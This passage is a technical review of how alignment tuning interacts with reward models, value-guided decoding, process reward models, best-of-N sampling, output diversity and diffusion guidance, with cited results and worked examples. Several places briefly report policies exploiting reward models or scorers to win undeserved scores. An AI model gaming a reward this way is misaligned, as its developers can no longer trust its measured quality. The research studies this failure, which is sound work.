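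Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state this argument in general form. Let L₁(θ) be the error of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from the starting policy, and Lᵢ(θ) its error on pairs from the policy after i updates. With unlimited data from the starting policy, training finds the parameters θ° that minimise L₁. The current policy needs the parameters θ* that minimise Lᵢ. By definition,

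$$L_i(\theta^\circ)\ge L_i(\theta^*)$$

and more data from the starting policy doesn't close the gap. Standard RLHF may therefore never reach the best policy, however much data and training it gets. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, which is realistic.

The size of the shift limits the damage. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, proved that

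$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}+\frac{K}{2}\,W$$

In the formula, W measures how far apart the old and new texts are, and K measures how sharply the score can change between similar texts. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large shift can be harmless. The experiments covered changes in language and writing quality, not changes in policy.

In experiments where the policy keeps changing, some reward models have failed and others have held up. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a run in which the reward model's score kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The cause may have been drift away from the training data, but the reward model had also been trained on only 10,000 attempts at the task, which may have been too few. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's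 true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy never learned to exploit the judge. That task had checkable answers, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong. Such groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, so it may not have changed much.

### Reusing old comparisons

Collecting new human comparisons after every update would solve the problem but costs too much. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to the ones that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the weight is

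$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w)\,\pi_i(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}$$

where π₁ is the starting policy and πᵢ the current one. The probability that a person prefers y_w would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With enough data, the weighted average matches what the developer would get by labelling new pairs from the current policy. In the summary example, the rare old summaries above 150 words would count most, and the line would start to slope downwards.

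The method, called OCRM, trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with the new weights and repeats. At each stage, it also updates the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. The table shows the percentage of the time each tuned model beat the dataset's reference answers, using the three-stage version of OCRM.

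| Task and model | DPO | Standard RL | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

OCRM wins in every row. It also won when GPT-4.1 nano was the labeller and judge, with 70.4% against 57.0% for standard reinforcement learning. But the corrected reward model may not account for most of the improvement. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6% and three-stage OCRM scored 71.7%. Changing the reference model while keeping the old reward model scored 67.5%, which is 7.9 points of the 12.1-point improvement.

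The correction was also very mild. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times more likely counts only about 1.1 times as much as before. Exponents up to 0.03, which make the correction much stronger, gave similar win rates. These tests used one random seed each, so small differences mean little. The tests show that retraining in stages improves RLHF, but they are weaker evidence that an outdated reward model caused the original loss.

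The experiments involve alignment, since the policy drifts during preference tuning. A company that wants to reuse a reward model for its next release may also be unable to compute the weights. They require the original policy's probability for every labelled response, which the company may not have if its comparisons include responses from other models.

### Giving the reward model access to the policy

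*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal states for each response as well as the text. A small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation, and the states' influence grows as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the layer that computes the score. It needs no new human labels because it treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss term spreads the scores further apart.

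On AlpacaEval 2, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B from 28.4% to 34.5% with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. On summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without using the policy's states, reached 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2, so the states seem to account for a little more than half of the gain there.

In the Llama run, the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Those comparisons didn't come from the policy in training, so the gain shows that the reward model improved in general, but not that it stayed accurate on the policy's responses as the policy changed. Training the reward model on its own rankings is also risky. If the policy finds a trick that gets undeserved high scores, the reward model labels the response that uses it as "preferred", and the update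 reinforces the mistake.

R2M also ties the reward model more closely to one policy, much as EAGLE draft models depend on their target's internal states. The win rate was 24.4% with an untrained attention module, below the result without R2M, and replacing the policy's states with random noise did about as badly. A reward model fitted to one policy's states would therefore probably need refitting before a developer used it with another policy.

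### A value function assumes who will finish the answer

Guided decoding needs scores before a response is complete. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, define the value of an unfinished text s as the average reward when the base model writes the rest:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)}\,[\,r(s,\text{rest})\,]$$

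At each position, the software then samples the next token t from

$$\pi(t\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(t\mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,t)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. This is exponential tilting again, applied to one token at a time and with an average future reward in the exponent.

In this rule, the base model supplies the probabilities that the software adjusts, and V's estimates are for answers that the base model finishes. After an update, the software automatically uses the new model's probabilities, but V's estimates are still for answers finished by the old model.

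Mudgal and colleagues trained their scorers in two ways, both using targets that depend on the base model. One method takes complete responses from the base model and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from each unfinished version. The other, CD-Q, trains the scorer so that the value it gives a text matches the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

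Suppose a model can continue a maths answer with token A, which starts a long derivation, or token B, which starts a short calculation. The old model finishes correctly 90% of the time after A and 50% after B. Preference tuning then teaches it to be brief. The new model often cuts derivations short but is better at short calculations, so it finishes correctly 60% of the time after A and 80% after B. Without guidance, both versions choose A and B equally often. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

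| Model | Guidance | Chooses A | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 50% | 70% |
| Old | Old scorer, λ = 5 | 88% | 85% |
| Tuned | None | 50% | 70% |
| Tuned | Old scorer, λ = 5 | 88% | 62% |
| Tuned | Refitted scorer, λ = 5 | 27% | 75% |

The old scorer raised accuracy by 15 points before the update but lowers it by 8 points afterwards. An operator who noticed the drop and strengthened the guidance would reduce accuracy further, because at very high λ the tuned model always chooses A and gets 60% right.

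Some changes in the policy don't do this kind of harm. If the tuned model finished correctly 60% of the time after A and 20% after B, the old scorer would be 30 points too high for both tokens. This error would multiply both tokens' probabilities by the same constant, which cancels out, so the choice would be as good as with a refitted scorer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) makes a similar point about rankings, but notes that the actual probabilities matter when a system uses them to decide how much computation to use on a question.

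Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. If V̂ is the scorer's prediction, V_old the true value under the policy behind its training data and V_new the true value under the policy now in use, then

$$\hat V-V_{\text{new}}=(\hat V-V_{\text{old}})+(V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}})$$

In the example, the first term is zero, and the second is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. More training data from the old policy could reduce only the first term.

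When Qiao and colleagues had a weak 2-billion-parameter model finish the solutions, the scorer's predictions were too high on average, especially on an unfamiliar set of visual maths problems. To correct this, they combine several scorers and give more weight to the lower predictions. That suits a policy that is simply weaker than the old one. But preference tuning may make some continuations more successful and others less so, and lowering scores wouldn't reliably correct their ranking.

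### Old scorers on tuned models

Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer trained on a model before alignment still worked well with the aligned version. They trained a CD-Q scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, then used it unchanged to guide a DPO-tuned version of the same model. The software sampled several blocks of text at a time and kept the one the scorer rated highest. At a total KL divergence of about 5 from the original model, half from DPO and half from the guidance, the tuned model needed 8 candidate blocks at a time, compared with 32 for a similar result when the same scorer guided the untuned model.

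The experiment didn't include a refitted scorer for comparison, but another result suggests that the old one had lost little effectiveness. With four candidates, guiding the DPO model did about as well as sampling four complete answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. That alternative doesn't rely on predicting how the policy will continue.

The test was easy, though. DPO and the scorer used the same reward, so the tuning probably left the order of good and bad continuations largely intact. Choosing whole blocks may also help, because the scorer then evaluates more of the text directly and predicts less. The experiment didn't include an update like the one in the A and B example, where tuning changes which openings lead to good answers. Mudgal and colleagues also moved scorers to larger PaLM 2 models without losing the benefit, but those were separate models rather than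 updates of one model.

Guidance can create a mismatch even if nobody updates the base model. A value function usually learns from the base model's own responses, but the guided system writes different ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this with iterative value refinement:

1. The software samples four responses per prompt from the base model, and a reward model scores them.
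2. The value function learns to predict each response's score from every unfinished version of it.
3. The software samples new responses with the value function guiding the base model, and trains the value function again on these.

In dialogue, a second round of training raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third added only 0.05. For summaries, the second round added 0.05. A developer could run the same loop on a newly tuned model, but this would only partly solve the problem, because each round depends on the reward model, which may be unreliable on the tuned model's responses.

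The same researchers swapped scorers between the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an uncensored variant. The table shows the percentage of responses to jailbreak prompts that were safe.

| Model answering | No scorer | Scorer from the safety-trained model | Scorer from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.87 | 96.14 | 97.48 |
| Uncensored | 65.27 | 81.04 | 86.17 |

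The safety-trained model did slightly better with the scorer trained on the uncensored model's responses than with its own, which suggests that matching the scorer to the model isn't decisive. The difference is small, though, at fewer than three answers on 200 test prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's responses were more varied and so more useful for training the scorer. A model that refuses nearly everything produces few harmful responses to train on. A developer who refits a safety scorer after safety training may therefore want to keep some of the old data.

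### Process reward models on other models' solutions

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) points out that researchers use the term "process reward model" for two different things. Some of these models estimate whether a step is correct, which doesn't depend on who writes the next step. Others are value functions, which estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. The training labels for value functions often come from sampling. If a model continues an unfinished solution 16 times and gets the right answer 12 times, the label is 0.75, but a different model might produce a label of 0.4 for the same unfinished solution.

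Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven public process reward models on policies from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They used MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and the harder AIME24 contest. Without a reward model, a system can sample many solutions and take the most common final answer. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than this majority vote when the search used Math-Shepherd or either of two RLHFlow reward models. All three had learned from solutions by Mistral or DeepSeek models. The table shows how much a well-chosen reward model and search method could add on MATH-500, in per cent.

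| Policy | Single answer | Majority vote | Best scorer and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The researchers conclude that process reward models transfer poorly between policies. But the reward models they compared also differed in their underlying models and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. Those trained mostly on data from Qwen models worked well on Llama too, and those that were better at finding wrong steps tended to be more useful in search. The weak ones may therefore have been inaccurate whichever policy they scored.

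One RLHFlow scorer was trained on solutions averaging 237 tokens, and the other on solutions averaging 333. The same policy used nearly twice as many tokens per problem with the second scorer as with the first. A scorer can evidently learn a preference for the length of its training solutions. Preference tuning often changes answer length, so an old scorer could pull a tuned model back towards its former style.

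How the system uses the scores also matters. With the weaker scorers, judging complete solutions usually worked better than choosing every step by score, because a step-by-step search that picks the wrong step early loses every solution the better step could have led to. Voting can also limit the damage from bad scores. In one comparison on MATH-500, picking the solution whose lowest step score was highest gave 83.0% with a Skywork scorer, while a majority vote that ignored the scores gave 86.8%. With a Qwen2.5-Math scorer, the two methods were almost equal. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen training data, from which another language model had removed wrong steps that were labeled correct.

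Newer scorers that judge whether each step is correct may transfer better. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one without human labels, using a Qwen2.5 model's own probabilities that each step is right. It beat majority voting by up to 6.9 percentage points when choosing among 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, a model from a different family. As a reward for reinforcement learning, it was also more robust than a scorer trained on human labels, although the policies sometimes learned to exploit it. This fits the idea that judging steps depends less on the policy than predicting the outcome does. Neither study compared one policy before and after preference tuning or safety training, so their results only suggest what an alignment update might do.

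### Steering with two small models

Another kind of guided decoding gets its scores from a pair of small language models, one tuned and one untuned. At each position, the software adjusts the large model's probabilities by the ratio between them:

$$\pi(t\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{large}}(t\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(t\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(t\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In logarithms, this adds α times the log-ratio of the small models to the large model's log-probability. The exponential tilting formula justifies this step. For complete responses, the log-ratio equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant, so the small pair transfers the reward's effect to the untuned large model.

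This assumes that all three models use the same tokens, that tuning would have changed the large model's odds by the same factors, and that the large model hasn't already had the same kind of training. In the Linux example, suppose the large model starts with the old probabilities, while one small model has the probabilities from before safety training and the other has those from after it. Tuning multiplied the probability of "I" by 14, "Use" by 0.29 and "To" by 0.4. With α = 1, the steering raises the large model's chance of opening with "I" from 5% to 70%, as intended.

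If the developer then safety-trains the large model directly, the model opens with "I" 70% of the time without steering. Leaving the steering on applies the same factors again and raises the figure to 99%, so almost every user would get a refusal. Turning the steering off would fix this case, but a developer who still needs it for another purpose would have to tune a new pair of small models that supplies only the change the large model still lacks.

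The token-level ratio also contains an implicit value function. The earlier formula for individual tokens shows that the ratio depends on how much reward the old model tends to earn after choosing a token, and here the old model is the small untuned one. If that model tends to write good completions after token A, but the large model does so after token B, the steering favours A, which is the same mistake the outdated scorer makes.

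## Does an aligned model gain less from sampling many answers?

A system that uses repeated sampling generates N answers to the same prompt and returns one. Best-of-N selection returns the answer that a reward model scores highest, and majority voting returns the most common final result.

Both methods depend on the samples differing in useful ways. If all 16 answers contain the same mistake, even a perfect reward model can't pick one without it, however much the wording varies. Voting also depends on the mistakes being different, so that no wrong answer gets more votes than the right one. Tuning can therefore improve a model's single answers while reducing what extra samples add, even when the reward model still fits the policy.

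### Better on one attempt, worse on sixteen

Suppose that before tuning, a model solves every question with probability 0.30 per attempt. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7^N. After tuning, the model solves 40% of the questions with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.02. The chance of at least one right answer is now

$$0.4\,(1-0.05^N)+0.6\,(1-0.98^N)$$

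| Attempts | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 45% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 57% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The untuned model is ahead from the second attempt on, and the tuned model needs 256 attempts to match the untuned model's result with 16. A test that used one attempt would show only the improvement from 30% to 39% after tuning.

The table reports pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. This is an upper limit for best-of-N, since the reward model still has to select the correct answer. The effect of tuning on voting depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If they are all different, the correct answer wins whenever it appears at least twice in 16 samples, which happens 97% of the time before tuning and 42% afterwards. If they are all the same, the correct answer needs at least nine votes,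 and voting succeeds 3% of the time before tuning and 40% afterwards.

### How much variety does preference tuning remove?

Preference tuning can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of people prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows this for both RLHF and DPO. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The odds that a person prefers A are 1.5 to 1, and ideal tuning raises these odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the tuned model's odds of giving A are about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

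Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity at each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero's post-training used only reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

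| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Preference tuning with DPO removed variety, but supervised fine-tuning removed more in both cases. The Think model, which had learned from answers written by only two teacher models, had little variety left for DPO to remove. The Instruct row isn't independent evidence, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model.

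On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers added 24% to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4% to Think's. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect, since Think was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Even with voting, the base model was less accurate than Think was on a single attempt.

A fairer comparison uses two models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning suppressed both scored about 49%. Voting added 15% for the RL-Zero model and 7% for Think. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also twice as varied. Suppressing the reasoning makes Think work in a way it wasn't trained to, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

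Some of the variety was lost simply because the models gave fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 57 to 64% of the loss on maths remained when they looked only at correct answers, compared with less than 10% on one of the coding tests. Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong, however varied the answers are. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

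Tuning doesn't always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produced more varied text than the data they were meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct both too much and too little variety. The result doesn't cover preference tuning, which the paper's review of earlier work links to less varied output.

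### Hundreds of attempts after reinforcement learning

Most evidence on large numbers of attempts comes from reinforcement learning on maths and code, where a program checks the answer, so it offers little direct evidence about preference tuning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

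The cause resembled the one in the invented example. Yue and colleagues plotted a smaller model's accuracy on each question and found that training had increased both the number of questions it almost always solved and the number it never solved. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original model's helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty during training left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse, so staying close to a reference model doesn't necessarily preserve useful variety.

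*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers reached by faulty reasoning. The trained models did better at every k when only answers with correct reasoning were counted. But luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Yue's team found the same crossover on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

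*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the choice of training problems. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

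The estimate is rough because one success can be luck. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and a 92% chance in 256 attempts (its pass@256). But an experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the main argument. When they trained only on problems with no successes among the eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

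Other studies have also reversed the narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model small hints from a teacher on problems it couldn't quite solve, which increased the number it could solve when given many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that narrowing happens when earlier supervised training has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off while single-attempt accuracy kept improving.

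Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that maths training usually raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy but lowered its pass@1024 on maths benchmarks. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, the same trained model's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

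They also sorted the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies may simply have been rare before training. Training raises pass@k when it makes a rare but valid strategy common and lowers it when it makes the strategy rarer, even if the model learns or forgets nothing.

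### Tuning a model for the selection step

Ordinary RLHF trains a model to raise the average reward of a single answer, which isn't the right goal if the system will generate several and keep the best. Suppose model A always writes answers worth 6 points, while model B writes one worth 10 a quarter of the time and one worth 3 otherwise. A is better on single answers, because B averages 4.75. If the system keeps the best of four answers, B has a 68% chance of at least one 10 and averages 7.8, while A still gets 6.

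Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, describe how selection changes the distribution of answers:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}(y)=N\,\pi(y)\,C(y)^{N-1}$$

Here C(y) is the share of the model's own answers that score lower than y. An answer reaches the user only if it beats the other N − 1. With N = 4, the system returns a median-scoring answer half as often as the model writes it, and a top-scoring answer four times as often. Ordinary tuning therefore puts effort into improving answers that users rarely see.

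The researchers proved that for any such procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary RLHF produce the best policy. The exact transformation depends on that unknown policy, so they use an approximation with three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** For each training prompt, the software samples 100 answers from the reference model. It replaces an answer's raw reward with u, the share of those 100 answers that it beats.
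2. **Transform.** The software applies a function suited to the selection procedure. For best-of-4 this is e^(10u), which makes moving from the 90th percentile to the top worth over 90 times as much as moving from the bottom to the middle.
3. **Optimise.** The developer runs ordinary RLHF, with its KL penalty, on the transformed reward.

The tests used a small PaLM 2 model, with four samples per prompt from both the tuned and untuned versions. Compared with the best existing method, InfAlign raised the tuned model's win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. In a third test, which measured safety against an attacker who asks four times and keeps the most harmful answer, the gain was up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 reward model judged the results, but it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smallest gains are uncertain.

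The method makes the model dependent on the selection procedure. If a company tuned model B for best-of-4 and later generated only one answer to cut costs, its users would get 4.75 points on average instead of the 6 that A would have given them. B would also do worse than A against the repeated attacker, who would almost always get an answer worth 3.

Changing only the number of samples seems less risky. In the helpfulness tests, e^(5u) worked better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, but both beat the existing methods at 2, 4 and 32 samples. Switching from best-of-N to protection against repeated attacks would matter more, because best-of-N benefits from improving the model's best answers, while protection against repeated attacks depends on improving its worst ones.

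### When more samples make the answer worse

Best-of-N also depends on the reward model's accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared the true quality of the answer it returns with that of a good comparison policy, π*. Ignoring constant factors, and once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

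R is the maximum reward, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the sampled model's answers. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers from π*. It is small when the sampled model often generates answers like those from π*.

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. More samples help until the two terms balance, at an N roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Beyond that point, sampling more increasingly selects for the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues constructed cases where the loss does grow with the square root of N, so the second term is not just a loose upper limit.

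Under this formula, a tuned model may need a different N. If π* gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampled model, C is one divided by the chance of a correct answer. In the example at the start of this section, C was 3.3 for every question before tuning. After tuning, it is about 1.05 for the questions the model has mastered and 50 for the difficult ones. For right-or-wrong tasks like these, a tighter version of the bound makes the best N roughly proportional to C. The difficult questions therefore need about 15 times as many samples as before, while extra samples on the mastered ones mostly give the reward model more chances to pick a wrong answer.

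The researchers tested this by generating up to 8,192 answers per GSM8K question with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. In related experiments on several models, accuracy with the weakest reward model rose at first and then fell as the number of answers, N, grew. They also tried a more cautious method they call inference-time pessimism. It picks at random among answers that score above a threshold, and each answer's chance of being picked is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, so a single overrated answer doesn't automatically win. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy compared with a single answer.

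| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimistic selection prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. These figures use the best caution setting for each case. A company would have to find that setting itself, and probably find it again after tuning changes the model's answers.

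## Why can image guidance weaken after preference tuning?

Best-of-N selection works on finished answers, but image guidance acts during generation. At every denoising step, the sampler combines the network's noise estimate for the user's prompt with its estimate for an empty prompt, using a guidance strength of w:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Guidance magnifies the difference between the model's estimates with and without the prompt. The same network produces both estimates, so preference tuning usually changes both, and guidance can't magnify a change they share. The tuned model may follow its prompt as strongly as before, but guidance doesn't strengthen the preference it has learned.

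### How much of the tuning gets through

Suppose tuning adds a shift s to the prompted estimate and a fraction a of the same shift to the empty-prompt estimate. The guided estimate becomes

$$(1+w)\bigl(\epsilon(z,c)+s\bigr)-w\bigl(\epsilon(z)+as\bigr)=\tilde{\epsilon}+\bigl[1+w(1-a)\bigr]\,s$$

The expression in square brackets is how strongly the shift affects the image. The table uses w = 6.5, which many programs state as a guidance scale of 1 + w = 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion.

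| Empty-prompt estimate | a | Strength of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps 60% of the shift | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Untuned | 0 | 7.5 |

When tuning moves both estimates equally, the preference has a strength of 1, while guidance multiplies the prompt's own effect by 7.5. If tuning moved the empty-prompt estimate further than the prompted one, the preference's effect could reverse. With a = 1.2, for example, its strength is −0.3, so guidance would push images slightly away from what people preferred.

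Real shifts won't be exactly proportional, and each step changes the image that the next step starts from. For a given noisy image, if the prompted estimate moves by s₁ and the empty-prompt estimate by s₂, the guided estimate moves by s₁ + w(s₁ − s₂). This formula also covers accidental damage. An error in the empty-prompt estimate alone shifts the guided estimate by w times that error in the opposite direction.

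### Why the largest boost can spoil an image

The preference has the strongest effect when the empty-prompt estimate comes from the untuned model. However, tuning only trained the network to improve images with a shift of s, and a shift 7.5 times as large may produce images that neither the original nor the tuned model would.

Strong guidance has side effects even without tuning. When Ho and Salimans varied the guidance strength w on a model trained on small photographs, the FID error score was lowest, at 2.43, when w = 0.3, and rose to 21.53 at w = 4. Part of that increase reflects lower variety, which FID penalises, but strongly guided images also had saturated colours.

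The two estimates also have to stay similar for a statistical reason. *Self-NPO* (2025) points out that if they were independent random noise with a variance of 1, the guided estimate would have a variance of 2w² + 2w + 1. At w = 6.5 that is 98.5, so the sampler would remove about ten times too much noise. With a correlation of ρ between the estimates, the variance is

$$1+2w(1+w)(1-\rho)$$

This is almost 2 even at a correlation of 0.99. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) takes a different approach and reaches a related conclusion, that the gap between the two estimates governs how sensitive the images are to the guidance setting.

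### Tuning the two estimates separately

Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested the middle case in *Diffusion-NPO*, using a DPO-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the prompted estimate. For the empty-prompt estimate, they compared the same tuned model with a merged model whose weights were 60% tuned and 40% original. This corresponds roughly to a = 0.6, because merging weights should be close to merging predictions when the changes are small. With the same random seeds, automatic scoring models gave higher scores to the images made with the merged model.

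Their full method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the empty-prompt estimate to favour images that people dislike. It needs no new data. The developer runs DPO again with the preferred and rejected images swapped, or, for methods with a reward model, replaces a reward of R with 1 − R. The weights for the empty-prompt estimate are then

$$\theta_{\text{neg}}=\theta+\alpha\eta+\beta\delta$$

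θ is the original weights, η is the change from ordinary tuning, and δ is the change from reversed tuning. α and β lie between 0 and 1. If reversed tuning were the exact opposite of ordinary tuning, a would equal α − β, and merging alone would give the same result. In practice, δ also contains changes that merging can't reproduce. Wang and colleagues found that they usually had to include some of η, because otherwise the two estimates differed too much.

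Another experiment used a completely untuned empty-prompt estimate (a = 0). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the score from HPSv2, a model trained to predict human preferences between images, from 27.19 to 26.96. Results on another scorer, PickScore, were slightly better. On the larger SDXL model, the images were blurry and scored 27.21 on HPSv2, below the 27.89 of SDXL without preference tuning. The paper used default guidance strengths unless it stated otherwise, so weaker guidance might have avoided some of these problems.

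### A missed gain or actual damage?

In the paper's main results table, NPO raises the HPSv2 score of the DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 25.05 to 27.60, a large improvement. The starting score is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives the DPO model 27.17 in one table and 27.19 in another. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) measured 27.75 for Diffusion-DPO and 27.36 for the untuned model, so tuning probably hadn't lowered the score.

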